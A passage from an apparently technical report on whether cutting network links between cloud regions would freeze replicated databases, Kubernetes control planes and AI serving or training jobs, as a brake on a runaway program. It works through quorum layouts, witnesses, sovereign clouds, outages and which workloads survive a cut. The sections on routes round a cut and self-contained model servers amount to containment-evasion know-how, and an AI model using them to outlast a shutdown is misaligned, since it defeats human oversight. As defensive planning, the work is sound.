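| Spanner, dual-region | Cross-region voting | Writes stop in both regions until a failover | Google Cloud, undated |
| Firestore, multi-region | Cross-region voting | The other regions carry on. Inferred: the isolated one stops writing | Google Cloud, May 2024 |
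| Aurora DSQL, multi-region | Cross-region voting | An isolated serving region stops reads and writes, and the other carries on | Brooker, December 2024 |
| DynamoDB global table, strong consistency | Cross-region voting | Inferred: the isolated region stops writing | AWS, undated |
| CockroachDB, set to survive a region failure | Cross-region voting | The other regions carry on. Inferred: the isolated one stops writing | Cockroach Labs, version 26.3 |
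| Cloud SQL or AlloyDB with replicas in other regions | Single writer | Inferred: the writing region carries on, and replicas elsewhere take no writes unless an operator promotes one | Google Cloud, May 2024 |
| DynamoDB global table, default | Every region writes | Inferred: both sides write. DynamoDB copies the backlog after reconnection | AWS, undated |
| Bigtable, several regions | Every region writes | Requests go to the nearest available copy, which may lack recent changes | Google Cloud, May 2024 |

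Spanner's dual-region form comes closest to the proposed brake. It has three voters in each of two regions of the same country, and a write needs votes from two in each region, so a cut between the regions stops writes in both. Google offers it in Australia, Canada, Germany, India and Japan. The freeze may be short, though, because Google recommends that the customer respond by switching to the main region alone, which usually takes less than a minute. Google's own automatic switch can take up to 45 minutes from the first sign of failure. To keep the database frozen, a government would have to stop both the customer and Google from making the switch.

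The next step is to read each database's settings rather than infer them from the product's name. Spanner is the easiest to check, since its administration interface has a field that gives the quorum type as region, dual-region or multi-region, according to Google Cloud's developer reference. DynamoDB global tables publish a running measurement of how late their copies are in the default mode, but not in the strongly consistent mode. For CockroachDB, the planner needs the survival goal of each database and of each "super region", a group of regions that the customer has set aside for certain data, because the two can differ.

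Witnesses are easy to miss. DynamoDB's witness doesn't appear in the customer's account in the region where it sits, and DSQL's has no address a customer could connect to. If the other two voting regions are cut off from each other, the side that can still reach the witness carries on. Someone who lists everything in the account, region by region, will find only those two regions and may conclude that the cut stops both sides.

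Only the customer and the provider can read these settings. A government planning a cut would need the provider to compile the inventory well before the emergency.

### Regions that AWS meant to stand alone

The single-region pattern is deliberate. When AWS gave up the idea of one global network, it built a complete copy of each service in each region. When it later added cross-region features, it took care to keep the dependencies between regions asynchronous and behind safety mechanisms that stop errors from spreading, according to All Things Distributed in 2018. AWS's own databases gained cross-region voting only in 2025, and customers have to choose it.

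AWS also aims for what it calls static stability, which means that a system keeps working in its existing state when something it depends on becomes unreachable. For example, changes to users and permissions in its identity service, IAM, go through a control plane in Northern Virginia for all of AWS's main group of regions, but each region checks permissions independently. If a cut isolated Frankfurt, nobody there could create a user or change a permission, but every existing user could keep working.

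A cut between regions works against a property that engineers have spent years building in, so changing a service is more likely to depend on another region than using it is. The planner's inventory therefore needs separate entries for changes and ordinary use.

### Sovereign clouds

The designers of some clouds went further and prepared for a cut like the one in the proposal. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is separate from AWS's other regions and lies entirely inside the European Union. AWS designed it to run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world, with no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU. Only staff who live in the EU control its daily operations. According to The Stack, a technology news site, AWS also promised it its own certificate authority, which certifies machines' identities, so that identity checks could continue during a disconnection.

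The sovereign cloud is a separate partition in AWS's sense of the word, as the regions in China are. AWS's cross-region features work only within a partition, so none of its own replicated databases can have voters both inside and outside the sovereign cloud. A customer could still build such a database, since systems in different partitions can connect over the internet.

Cutting off the sovereign cloud would thus freeze almost nothing inside it. Cutting off an ordinary European region would do more, because the administrative functions that run from Virginia would stop. By AWS's own account, most services have a control plane in each region, and only a small set, including IAM and the domain name service Route 53, run theirs from a single region. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, therefore goes too far in describing all ordinary AWS regions as relying on one control plane in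 the United States. A system loose inside the sovereign cloud would keep even the functions that an ordinary region would lose, and could go on creating users and starting machines.

The cut would still confine that system with little disruption, because hospitals and public offices inside the cut-off area would keep their services. Credentials from one partition don't work in another, which makes it harder for the system to move out even before the cut. But a planner should count this as quarantine and find another way to stop the machines.

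Stopping them would take people inside the EU, whom a foreign government might find it hard to instruct. AWS has set up an advisory board with a legal duty to act in the sovereign cloud's interest, and it lists independent operation during a disruption among the matters the board covers. Critics doubt that the separation holds in law. InfoQ (2026) reports the argument that American courts can require a parent company to hand over data held by its subsidiaries, wherever the data is. But a power to demand data doesn't give a court a way to halt a running program.

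Customers may also have prepared a way around the cut. AWS has published a guide to designing systems that can fail over from one partition to another if laws or politics cut off access to one. If a program's owner has followed the guide, the program might stop in one partition and restart in the other.

### Signs that an inventory is wrong

An entry that says "multi-region" is worth checking. A customer of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can choose the "US" or "EU" multi-region, but BigQuery then stores the data in two zones of a single region within that area. DSQL is known for spanning regions, but many customers may run it in only one. In May 2026, AWS made single-region DSQL clusters available in five more regions, including Stockholm and Mumbai (AWS, 2026).

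An entry based on an old document may be out of date. The AWS paper on fault isolation, whose text dates from November 2022, states that AWS offers no synchronous copying between regions. That stopped being true in 2025, as AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB global tables with multi-Region strong consistency is now generally available* (2025) shows. An entry can also go out of date without any new document, because a customer can move a Spanner database from one region to several, or back, with no downtime. DynamoDB entries are less likely to go out of date this way, because a customer can't change a global table's consistency mode after creating it.

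The hardest errors to find involve a regional service that depends on a global one. An S3 storage bucket belongs to one region, and programs there can read and write its files without relying on other regions. But bucket names must be unique across a partition, so creating or deleting a bucket in the main partition requires a check with Northern Virginia. Creating a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several machines, requires a new entry in Route 53, whose control plane is also in Virginia. A guide on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, lists many of these dependencies.

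AWS's service for temporary credentials is an example of how such a list goes out of date. In 2022, programs that used its default address sent their requests to Virginia. According to AWS's current documentation, a local copy now answers those requests in regions that AWS enables by default. In regions that customers have to enable themselves, a single region still handles them. So after a cut, the same program with the same settings might be able to renew its credentials in one region but not in another.

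When a Google Cloud Storage bucket spans regions, the service copies files between them asynchronously but writes metadata, such as which version of a file is newest, to several regions before confirming a change. An isolated region would therefore probably have to refuse new files, even though asynchronous copying alone would let it accept them.

Past outages can reveal hidden links between regions, because a fault in one region then causes errors in others. During the October 2025 failure in Virginia, AWS warned that IAM updates and other global features might be affected, Sayer reported in *Network World*. In June 2025 a faulty policy change at Google entered the regional databases of Service Control, which checks customers' quotas. Google's systems copied the change around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, according to the incident report quoted by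 Willison (2025).

In the Google case, each region checked quotas against its own copy of the policies, and Service Control crashed because of what that copy contained. A region that had lost its links a minute earlier would have missed the faulty change and kept running, at least until something else failed. The case therefore doesn't prove that Service Control would stop during a cut. For each global dependency, an inventory should record whether the regional service waits for an answer from elsewhere or works from a local copy, because only a service that waits will stop when the links go down.

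## Working out which cuts freeze which services

A planner who knows where a service's voters are can predict the effect of most cuts by counting the voters in each connected part of the network. A consensus group stops writing everywhere only if no part has a write quorum, meaning enough voters to commit a write. If one part has a quorum, the service can usually continue there, and isolating a single region almost always leaves such a part.

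### The rule

A clean cut divides the network into pieces. Machines within a piece can all reach one another, and no message passes between pieces. Some real faults instead leave one machine in contact with both sides.

A group can write in a given piece of the network only if that piece holds enough of the group's voters to meet its write quorum. With the usual majority quorum, the group freezes everywhere if no piece holds more than half of its voters.

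Suppose a cut isolates one region that has r of a majority group's n voters, leaving n − r on the other side. The group freezes everywhere only if neither side has more than half the voters, which requires r to be exactly n/2. This can't happen in a group with an odd number of voters, as etcd recommends. If r is not n/2, the group carries on either inside or outside the isolated region.

Cutting every link between regions isolates each region. The group then freezes everywhere unless one region holds more than half of the voters.

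If a runaway program exists only in one region, planners only need to ensure that region has fewer than w voters, and the service can keep running for everyone else. But if the program has copies elsewhere, or nobody knows where it runs, moving its database to another region does little to stop it.

### Six layouts

North, South and East are invented regions. The table shows what happens to six groups that use majority quorums.

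| Voters in North, South and East | n | w | A cut isolates one region | A cut separates all three regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | North keeps writing, whichever region the cut isolates | North keeps writing |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | The other two regions keep writing | Nobody can write |
| 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 3 | The other two regions keep writing | Nobody can write |
| 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 3 | North keeps writing, even if it is the isolated region | North keeps writing |
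| 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 3 | Isolating North or South stops all writes, and isolating East stops none | Nobody can write |
| 2, 2 and a witness in East | 5 | 3 | The other two regions keep writing | Nobody can write |

Of the six layouts, only 2-2-0 freezes the service everywhere when one region is isolated. In 1-1-1, 2-2-1 and the witness layout, the service continues in the other two regions. If the leader was in the isolated region, the other two elect a new one. If it wasn't, the majority side has only lost a follower and needs no election, according to etcd. According to Cockroach Labs' *Replication Layer*, the handover in CockroachDB should take a few seconds and starts only when a request needs the data. A program in South would experience at most a short pause.

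In the 3-1-1 layout, if someone isolates North to stop a program there, the program keeps a working database, while users in South and East lose theirs.

A single database can also contain many groups, and the planner has to apply the rule to each one separately. CockroachDB splits its data into sections called ranges, each with its own voters, and large installations have tens of thousands of ranges, according to Cockroach Labs' *Availability and region failure* (2019). Suppose a shop keeps its customer list in a group with all three voters in North and its orders in a 1-1-1 group. After a cut isolates North, only programs in North can change the customer list, and only programs outside North can change the orders. A transaction that has to change both fails everywhere, even though each group still has a quorum.

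### How thorough a total freeze has to be

In the 1-1-1 and 2-2-1 layouts, any two regions together hold a write quorum. A single surviving route between two of them is enough to restart writes there, even if that route runs through a fourth region that holds no voters.

Spreading the voters further makes a total freeze harder. If five regions have one voter each, any three connected regions have a quorum, so a cut into two pieces always leaves a quorum on one side. To freeze the service, the planner would have to separate at least eight of the ten pairs of regions, by splitting them into groups of two, two and one.

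Even that would not freeze the many groups whose voters are all in one region. Separating the availability zones inside the region could freeze such a group, because the same arithmetic applies to zones. But this is a different operation from cutting regions apart, and it would need the provider's cooperation inside its own network.

### Witnesses and weighted votes

In the 2-2-0 layout, the group stops completely whenever North and South lose contact, which is why customers want a witness to break ties. A witness in East gives the group five votes, and whichever side can still reach East has three. Adding a witness therefore removes the only case in the table where isolating one region stops the group completely.

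The effect depends on where the witness is. If it is in North, the layout becomes 3-2, and North can keep writing when a cut isolates it. If the witness is in East and a cut isolates only East, North and South still have four of the five votes and keep writing. But the group has lost its tie-breaker, so a second cut, between North and South, would freeze it.

Some systems let the operator give certain voters more than one vote. The planner then applies the same rule but adds up weights instead of counting voters. Galera Cluster, which keeps copies of a MariaDB database on several machines, accepts weights from 0 to 255, with a default of 1. MariaDB's *Quorum Control with Weighted Votes* gives the example of two sites with two machines each, where each machine has weight 2 at the main site and weight 1 at the second. The total is 6, so a quorum needs more than 3. If the link between the sites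 fails, the main site has 4 and carries on. With equal weights, both sites would stop.

A machine with weight 0 doesn't count toward quorum. If a group has two machines with weights 1 and 0, the first keeps quorum when they are cut off from each other and the second loses it. An operator can change these weights while the database is running, so a planner with a correct list of machines and locations may still get the wrong answer. Galera also calculates "more than half" from the last group that had quorum, so cutting regions off one after another can have a different result from cutting them all off at once.

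Apache ZooKeeper's *ZooKeeper Internals* describes a two-level scheme and recommends it for services spread over distant sites. The operator divides the servers into groups, and a quorum needs a majority of the servers in each of a majority of groups. With nine servers in three groups of three, two servers from each of two groups form a quorum of four, while an ordinary majority would need five.

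If each group fills one region, both rules give the same result for a clean cut. Isolating one region leaves the other two running, and separating all three freezes the service. The results can differ if machines also fail. Suppose a cut isolates one region and one server is down in each of the other two. Four servers remain in contact, two per region. The two-level rule lets these four continue, but an ordinary majority rule would stop them.

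### Write quorums smaller than a majority

In the cases so far, any piece of the network that could commit writes could also elect a leader, because both took a majority. Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman (2016) proved in *Flexible Paxos* that the two quorums can have different sizes. Every election quorum must overlap every write quorum, but two write quorums need not overlap, nor need two election quorums. If electing a leader takes e votes, e + w must be greater than n.

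Operators have a reason to choose a smaller write quorum: it speeds up writes, which are constant, and slows only leader elections, which are rare. Ten voters could commit each write with three votes and need eight to elect a leader. In a simulated network of eight voters, Howard and colleagues reduced the write quorum from five to four. The average delay fell from 42 to 37 milliseconds, and throughput rose from 198 to 264 requests per second. Some of that gain came from sending messages only to as many voters as necessary, which the ordinary version did not do.

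Suppose a service has five voters, A to E, with A as leader, an election quorum of four and a write quorum of two. A cut leaves A and B on one side and C, D and E on the other. A can keep writing because its own vote and B's make up a write quorum. The larger side freezes because its three voters can't elect a leader, and they can't write without one.

This is safe because a new leader needs promises from four voters. Once four voters have promised to ignore A, only one might still accept A's writes, and A needs two. Any four voters also include at least one of the two that stored each earlier write, so the new leader learns of every write A has committed.

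| Pieces after the cut (A is leader) | Election quorum 3, write quorum 3 | Election quorum 4, write quorum 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B / C, D, E | C, D and E elect a leader and write | A and B keep writing |
| A / B, C, D, E | The four elect a leader and write | The four elect a leader and write |
| A, B / C, D / E | Nobody can write | A and B keep writing |
| A / B, C / D, E | Nobody can write | Nobody can write |

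With flexible quorums, the planner has to know where the leader is as well as where the voters are. The group freezes everywhere if the leader's piece has fewer than w voters and no piece has enough voters both to elect a new leader and to write. A leader can move at any time, so a prediction may be wrong within hours.

A and B can carry on only while A keeps running. If A crashes during the cut, or its operator restarts it for maintenance, the group needs a new leader and can't elect one until at least four voters are in contact. The service might therefore keep running when the cut begins but stop hours later.

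Flexible quorums also help the 2-2-0 layout, the only one in the first table that a single isolation could freeze. Howard and colleagues point out that with four voters the write quorum can safely drop from three to two while the election quorum stays at three, and they describe the change as trivial to make. If North and South then lose contact, the side with the leader keeps writing instead of freezing.

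An operator could also choose the opposite extreme and require every voter to accept every write. Cutting off a single voter would then stop writes everywhere, as a brake should. But the failure of any single voter would do the same, so an operator who cares about uptime has little reason to choose this design. Spanner's dual-region configuration, which needs votes from both regions for each write, is a milder version.

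### FlexiRaft at Meta

Meta uses a flexible version of Raft for its MySQL databases, which hold Facebook's social graph and much of the data behind its messaging and advertising. *FlexiRaft* (Yadav and Rahut, 2023) describes a typical database with one full copy in each of three regions. Each copy has two witnesses in its region, which are servers that store only the recent log. All nine servers vote, so under ordinary Raft a write would need five votes, at least two of them from other regions.

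Meta's engineers found this too slow. In FlexiRaft's dynamic mode, a write needs only a majority of the voters in the leader's own region, so two of three. The leader still sends every write to the other regions, but according to Meta (2023) it ignores their votes. In Yadav and Rahut's tests, where each group of servers shared a data centre, the average write took 12 milliseconds in this mode and 29 under ordinary Raft. Adding voters slowed Raft but not FlexiRaft.

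To replace the leader, a candidate normally needs a majority of the voters in the old leader's region. Meta says the candidate also needs a majority in its own region, or its first log entry might never commit. If the candidate can't be sure which server led most recently, it may need majorities in more regions, and in the worst case in all of them.

| Cut | Ordinary Raft, five votes of nine | FlexiRaft, dynamic mode |
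|---|---|---|
| Isolates the leader's region | The other two regions elect a leader and write | The leader's region keeps writing, and the others can't replace it |
| Isolates another region | The remaining two regions keep writing | The leader's region keeps writing |
| Separates all three regions | Nobody can write | The leader's region keeps writing |

The FlexiRaft column is inferred from the election and write rules, because both papers discuss failures of servers and regions more than deliberate cuts. No cut between regions can completely stop a FlexiRaft database. Users in other regions can still read old data, and a program running beside the leader can write as before. Meta's usual recovery time of about two seconds does not help the other regions, because the votes they need are on the other side of the cut.

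These databases do freeze in an unusual case. Suppose the leader is in North, and a short network fault prompts one server in South and one in East to stand for election at the same time. Each gets the vote of one of North's two followers. Then the leader crashes, and a cut isolates South. North still has two working voters, but the crashed leader might have cast the deciding vote for the candidate in South. The servers outside South cannot rule this out, so no new leader can safely take over until South or the crashed server comes back. Yadav and Rahut prevent this by having a candidate hold a trial vote first and start a real election only if it would win.

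FlexiRaft also offers a static mode, in which the customer specifies the quorums in advance. In one of Yadav and Rahut's examples, a write needs majorities in two of five data centres on one continent or in two of three on another. Electing a leader needs majorities in four of the five and in two of the three. If the two continents lose contact, the leader's side keeps writing, but neither side can elect a replacement. Another example uses the same numbers for the two coasts of a country, but each write must meet the requirement on both coasts, so a cut between them freezes the database everywhere.

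Raft also requires any two election quorums to overlap. Yadav and Rahut present this as protection against two leaders. *FlexiRaft* (2024), a blog review with the same title as their paper, objects that they should have said only Raft needs this overlap, to ensure that each new leader already holds every committed entry. In Paxos, it is enough for election quorums to overlap with write quorums. An election quorum of four out of five meets both requirements, so the earlier example with A and B works in either protocol.

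Newer designs for distant regions use similar arithmetic. In *CD-Raft*, a prototype from 2026, a write needs a majority in the leader's region and a majority in one other region. Electing a new overall leader takes all but one of the regions. With three regions, isolating the leader's region moves the service to the other two, and separating all three freezes it. With five regions, if a cut leaves the leader's region connected to only one other, those two keep accepting writes, and the other three can't elect a replacement because they need a fourth. Each region behaves like one voter in the example with an election quorum of four and a write quorum of two.

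### Cuts that arrive during a membership change

Databases often move voters between machines, and a group can be briefly easier to freeze during a move. Cockroach Labs gives the example of a range with one voter in each of three regions, X, Y and Z. To move the voter in X to another machine in the same region, perhaps because the old machine is due for maintenance, the database used to add the new voter before removing the old one. For a moment the range had four voters, two of them in X, and a quorum of three.

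Region X then held exactly half the votes. If it failed at that moment, the two voters left in Y and Z were one short of a majority, and the range stopped until X came back. A cut that isolated X would have frozen the range on both sides, because the two voters inside X would also have been one short. Removing the old voter first is no better, because it leaves only two voters, in Y and Z, and isolating either region would freeze the range.

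Only a few groups would be in this state when a cut came, but a large database probably always has some. Suppose a database has 20,000 ranges and each spends a thousandth of its time in such a move. About 20 would be mid-move when the cut came, and if the moves were spread evenly over three regions, about seven would be in the isolated region. Those seven ranges would freeze everywhere, and so would any transaction that needed them. They couldn't finish their moves during the cut, because changing membership also needs a quorum.

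In 2019, CockroachDB 19.2 closed this gap by adopting Raft's original procedure, which requires majorities of both the old and the new group. In the example, Y and Z provide two of the three votes in each group, so the range survives the loss of X. *Weighted majorities* describes another solution for systems that change one thing at a time. Each voter starts with weight 2, and the operator changes one weight by 1 at each step.

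| Step | Voter in Y | Voter in Z | Old voter in X | New voter in X | Share of votes in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 6 |

No region ever reaches half, so isolating one region never freezes the group.

Repairs during the cut can also freeze the side that would otherwise have kept running. Suppose a group of three has lost contact with one member, and an operator on the larger side adds a replacement before removing the missing one. The group now has four members and needs three votes. If the replacement never joins because someone mistyped its address, only two members can vote, and they can't even undo the change. etcd's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from an older version of the software, advises removing the missing member first,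 which keeps the quorum at two. By default, etcd also rejects additions that would make a group lose its quorum.

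## Finding out what keeps running once writes stop

A consensus group that loses its quorum immediately stops confirming writes, but the programs that use it may keep running for minutes or months. To predict what a cut will halt, a planner has to check committed writes, reads of existing data, the control plane, and already running programs separately.

At the bank from the earlier examples, payments fail as soon as the account database loses quorum, but nearly all of the bank's computers keep working, and the program that draws the web pages keeps running. If the control plane has lost its quorum too, the bank's engineers can't start more copies of that program.

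The account database and the control plane usually have separate consensus groups, so a cut may stop writes to one but not the other. A cut between regions normally leaves a region's control plane with all its voters connected. To stop its writes, a planner would need either a control plane with voters in several regions or a cut between zones within the region.

### Kubernetes without its database

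Kubernetes is the clearest example of what a frozen control plane does, because it keeps all its records in etcd. It runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. For every pod, etcd holds the state the operator asked for and the state Kubernetes last observed.

*Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (Barletta, Cinque and colleagues, 2024) describes how the parts of Kubernetes fit together. Every other part reads and writes etcd through the API server, which alone has direct access. The scheduler assigns pods to machines. The controller manager compares the requested state with the observed one and corrects any difference. On each machine, a program called the kubelet starts the pods assigned to it and restarts them if they fail.

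When an operator asks for ten copies of a program instead of five, the API server records the new number in etcd. The controller manager finds five copies missing and creates a record for each, the scheduler adds a machine's name to each record, and the kubelets on those machines start the programs. Every step except the last is a write to etcd, so without a quorum the request fails at the start. According to the Kubernetes documentation, when most members of an etcd group have permanently failed, the cluster can't change its state or schedule new pods, although pods already scheduled might continue to run.

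Programs that are already running can continue because each kubelet carries on with the last instructions it received. If a program crashes, the kubelet can probably restart it on the same machine. If the whole machine fails, the cluster can't move its pods elsewhere because that requires writing new records to etcd, so it runs fewer pods as machines fail.

Freezing etcd also prevents an operator from using Kubernetes to end the program they are trying to contain. The Kubernetes troubleshooting guide lists stopping a pod among the operations that fail when the API server is down. The operator then has to shut down the machines some other way, for instance through the cloud provider. In exchange, the program can't use Kubernetes to start more copies of itself. If the operator still has working access to the cluster, it makes sense to stop the pods before cutting any connections.

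It is less clear whether reads keep working. Prometheus Operator's *Etcd Insufficient Members*, a guide for engineers responding to an alert, states both that the API rejects reads and writes and that it becomes read-only. Both can be true of different requests. Barletta and colleagues note that etcd checks with a quorum before it answers a read, but that the API server keeps a cache and uses it heavily. Requests that the cache can answer would probably succeed, and the rest would fail.

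Google Cloud publishes a table of failures for Google Distributed Cloud, its version of Kubernetes for customers' own data centres. If at least half of the control-plane machines fail, the cluster loses its quorum. For this case, the table lists "no disruption" to running workloads and "possible disruption" of unknown length to managing them. If etcd has failed, Google lists "no disruption" on the condition that the workloads do not rely on the Kubernetes control plane.

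A cluster with a frozen control plane could keep running for a long time. The certificates its parts use to prove their identity to one another expire after a year, and Google recommends renewing them by upgrading the cluster, which a frozen control plane can't do. But expired certificates don't disrupt programs that never contact the control plane.

### What fault injection has found

The documentation describes how Kubernetes should behave. Barletta and colleagues tested its actual behavior by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and recording the results. In each of 8,782 experiments on a small cluster of one control-plane machine and four others, they corrupted or dropped a single message on its way to etcd.

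In 245 of these, the cluster stalled, meaning it could no longer react properly to changes, though existing services stayed up. A test client sent requests to a web service on the cluster throughout. It recorded no significant change during 228 of the stalls. During the other 17 it got slower answers, but the service stayed reachable.

This supports the documentation only indirectly, because the experiments put wrong values into a working etcd and never took away its quorum. They relate to quorum loss because Barletta and colleagues, in sorting 81 real Kubernetes failures, count an unreachable control-plane quorum as a kind of stall. The client also sent requests for only 30 seconds, which is too short for most hidden dependencies to show, and the service it called kept no data and didn't need DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a network address.

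*Impact of etcd Deployment on Kubernetes, Istio, and Application Performance* (2020) reports tests in which etcd became slow under heavy load. The controllers must hold leases to act, and when they lost those leases, they stopped making decisions. As demand rose, a service that started with ten pods got no new ones, and its pods became overwhelmed and failed until only a fraction were left. In other runs, the service grew to 20 pods. Losing the quorum would block new pods in the same way.

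A frozen cluster suits programs whose load stays constant. A hospital's booking site may collapse when patients who can't get through keep reloading the page, but a runaway program that controls its own load doesn't have this problem.

A control plane that works intermittently can do more damage than one that is completely down. Barletta and colleagues describe a case in which the API server kept dropping out after a fault at startup. The kubelets couldn't report that their machines were healthy, so Google's autoscaler deleted and recreated large numbers of them, even though their applications were running correctly. Kubernetes stops evicting pods when every machine looks unhealthy, but that safeguard didn't prevent the autoscaler from deleting the machines themselves. If regions are cut off from one another, a similar tool outside the frozen cluster might stop programs that would otherwise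 have kept running.

Operators have few ways to find out in advance what keeps running once writes stop. Chen, Goudarzi and Toosi (2025), in *Resilience Evaluation of Kubernetes in Cloud-Edge Environments via Failure Injection*, compared eight fault-injection tools and found that only the one Barletta and colleagues built could target the control plane.

### The strikes on AWS in the Middle East

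In March 2026 AWS lost most of its United Arab Emirates (UAE) region within a day, and it recorded in its public log what failed and in what order. The region has three availability zones, numbered 1 to 3. Iran was attacking Gulf states that host American bases, in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the strikes were probably the first on a data centre in a conflict.

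At about 16:30 local time on 1 March, drones hit zone 2 and started a fire, and the fire department cut the power, including the generators. According to AWS (2026), S3 kept working normally because it was designed to survive the loss of a zone. Customers could still start virtual machines in the other two zones, though sometimes slowly because of high demand. Some commands for changing network settings failed, even for machines in the healthy zones, and AWS took most of a day to restore them.

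About 17 hours after the first strike, zone 3 lost power too. S3 and DynamoDB began returning errors at high rates. Customers couldn't start a machine anywhere in the region, and the website and command-line tools they use to manage their accounts were disrupted. AWS said existing machines in zone 1 should not be affected.

| | Zone 2 down | Zones 2 and 3 down |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to S3 | Normal | High error rates |
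| Reading from S3 | Normal | High error rates |
| Starting new machines | Possible in zones 1 and 3 | Impossible at first, then restricted |
| Machines already running | Unavailable in zone 2, unaffected elsewhere | AWS expected no effect in zone 1 |

"Should not be affected" was a forecast. Later on 2 March, AWS reported that zone 1 was still operating normally, although some services there had problems because they depended on the damaged zones. AWS did not publish how many programs kept running. Users may have noticed little difference between a stopped program and one that had lost its database. The Stack reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and digital platform went down, which the bank attributed to a regional IT disruption without naming AWS.

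Fortune (2026) noted that the damage caused only local disruption, unlike earlier AWS software failures that spread around the world, but the disruption was prolonged. At the end of April, AWS said that the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, though some workloads still functioned normally, and that repairs would take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in zone 2. It was still trying to recover resources in zone 3 and in zone 1, which by then it also counted as affected.

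The neighbouring region in Bahrain fared worse. A drone that landed near one facility disabled a zone in March, and AWS advised customers to move. A second zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. In September AWS gave up on all data held only there, as Markovic (2026) also reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers had moved by then.

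### How far the case applies to a cut

The strikes destroyed or switched off machines rather than partitioning a network. AWS has not said that any service lost a quorum, but it is reasonable to infer that DynamoDB did. If each piece of a table had one voter in each zone, only one of three voters was left, and a majority needs two.

S3's errors probably had another cause as well. On 3 March, about 30 hours after the region lost its second zone, AWS reported that customers could retrieve newly written objects, but that reads of older ones still often failed and would not fully recover until the damaged buildings were restored. A shortage of votes alone would not explain this difference, which suggests that parts of the older objects were on machines without power.

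S3 began accepting new objects again before AWS had repaired the buildings. AWS had said it was changing S3's software to work with the infrastructure that remained. That change probably restored the writes, and if so, a provider that wanted to end a freeze needed about a day to do it under wartime conditions.

If the UAE region had been cut off from other regions, DynamoDB and S3 would probably have kept working inside it, and programs there could have started more machines. A cut between the zones would resemble the strikes more closely, but it would leave the machines in all three zones running. Either cut would stop fewer programs than the drones did, and the old data would still be there when the links returned.

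AWS's Tokyo region gives a clearer example of a control-plane failure, because nothing was physically damaged. For nearly six hours on 11 November 2026, customers had trouble starting machines, mainly in one zone. AWS reported that existing machines were unaffected during the first three hours. Later, existing machines could lose their connections, but only if customers changed their network settings, which AWS advised against. AWS's data on the health of machines was also missing or late for part of the time. An operator relying on such data after a cut might not be able to tell whether the cut had stopped the program it was meant to stop.

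### AI models that are already answering requests

An AI model consists of weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during training. To serve a model (run it to answer requests), a server loads the weights from storage into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs read the weights to answer each request but don't change them, so the calculation itself does not need a quorum.

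The steps around a model's calculation may need database writes. A typical service looks up the address of a free server, checks the user's credentials, and records the conversation and the bill. If the software has to store the user's message before it calls the model, a frozen database stops the service and leaves the GPUs idle. If it puts records in a queue to write later, it can keep answering until the queue is full.

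ChatGPT went down on 11 December 2024 because of a dependency of this sort. According to OpenAI's incident report, new monitoring software made every machine in its large clusters send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers. These requests overloaded the servers and took down the control plane. The model servers could have kept running, but programs found one another through DNS, which relied on the control plane. Stored addresses hid the problem for about 20 minutes, and OpenAI's services failed as those addresses expired. The outage lasted more than four hours, partly because engineers needed the control plane to remove the software.

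OpenAI's outage shows how much a commercial service can depend on the control plane. The cause was overload, not a lost quorum, but a quorum loss that left the API servers unable to answer could have the same effect. Barletta and colleagues' test service did not use DNS, which may be why it survived so many faults. A program can avoid this dependence on the control plane by storing the addresses it needs, or by running the model and everything that uses it on one machine.

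AWS's list of affected services in the UAE includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to ready-made models, and SageMaker, which they use to train and run their own. The list doesn't distinguish between running models that stopped responding and failures to start new ones.

### Training runs and the programs that schedule them

A training run needs more machines and depends on all of them throughout. Thousands of GPUs each process some of the data, and at every step they combine their results before any can continue. If a run spans two regions in this way, a cut between them halts it at once, although no quorum is involved. A run inside one region doesn't need a database to take its next step, because its GPUs exchange results directly.

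A training run writes checkpoints, copies of the weights and other training data from which it can resume after a fault. At full precision, a checkpoint for a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 4.8 terabytes, assuming 12 bytes for each weight and its running averages. Sending that to another region at 10 gigabits a second would take over an hour, so it makes sense to keep checkpoints in the same region as the run, where they survive a cut between regions. If storage does freeze, the run may stop with an error or continue unsaved and risk losing more work, depending on how the developers wrote the program.

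A job scheduler decides which machines each run gets, and many schedulers keep their records in a coordination service. Barletta and colleagues note that comparable systems store their state in etcd, ZooKeeper or Consul. If the coordination service loses its quorum, queued jobs can't start. Running jobs continue until a fault requires the scheduler to restart them.

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models can be used to estimate how long that takes. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one about every three hours. If faults are equally likely on every GPU, a run with a sixteenth as many GPUs would go 16 times as long between interruptions, and a single eight-GPU machine would go about nine months.

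| Workload when the scheduler freezes | What ends it | Rough running time |
|---|---|---|
| Job still in the queue | It never starts | None |
| Training on 16,000 GPUs | The next fault | 3 hours |
| Training on 1,000 GPUs | The next fault | 2 days |
| Model on one eight-GPU machine, with addresses from the control plane | Stored addresses expire | 20 minutes, if OpenAI's case is typical |
| Model on one eight-GPU machine, self-contained | The next fault | 9 months |

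These averages could easily be wrong by a factor of a few. Meta's interruptions include software faults that a kubelet might fix locally, and newer hardware may fail more or less often. But the rows differ too much for such errors to change their order. A freeze would end the largest training runs within hours, while about 89 of a hundred self-contained servers, each running its own copy of a finished model, would still be working after a month.

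The estimates hold only if the scheduler's own consensus group loses its quorum. If all of a scheduler's voters are in the same region as its machines, it can keep restarting failed jobs after that region is cut off, and even the largest run could continue for as long as the region had power and spare parts.

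## Testing whether the software stops as designed

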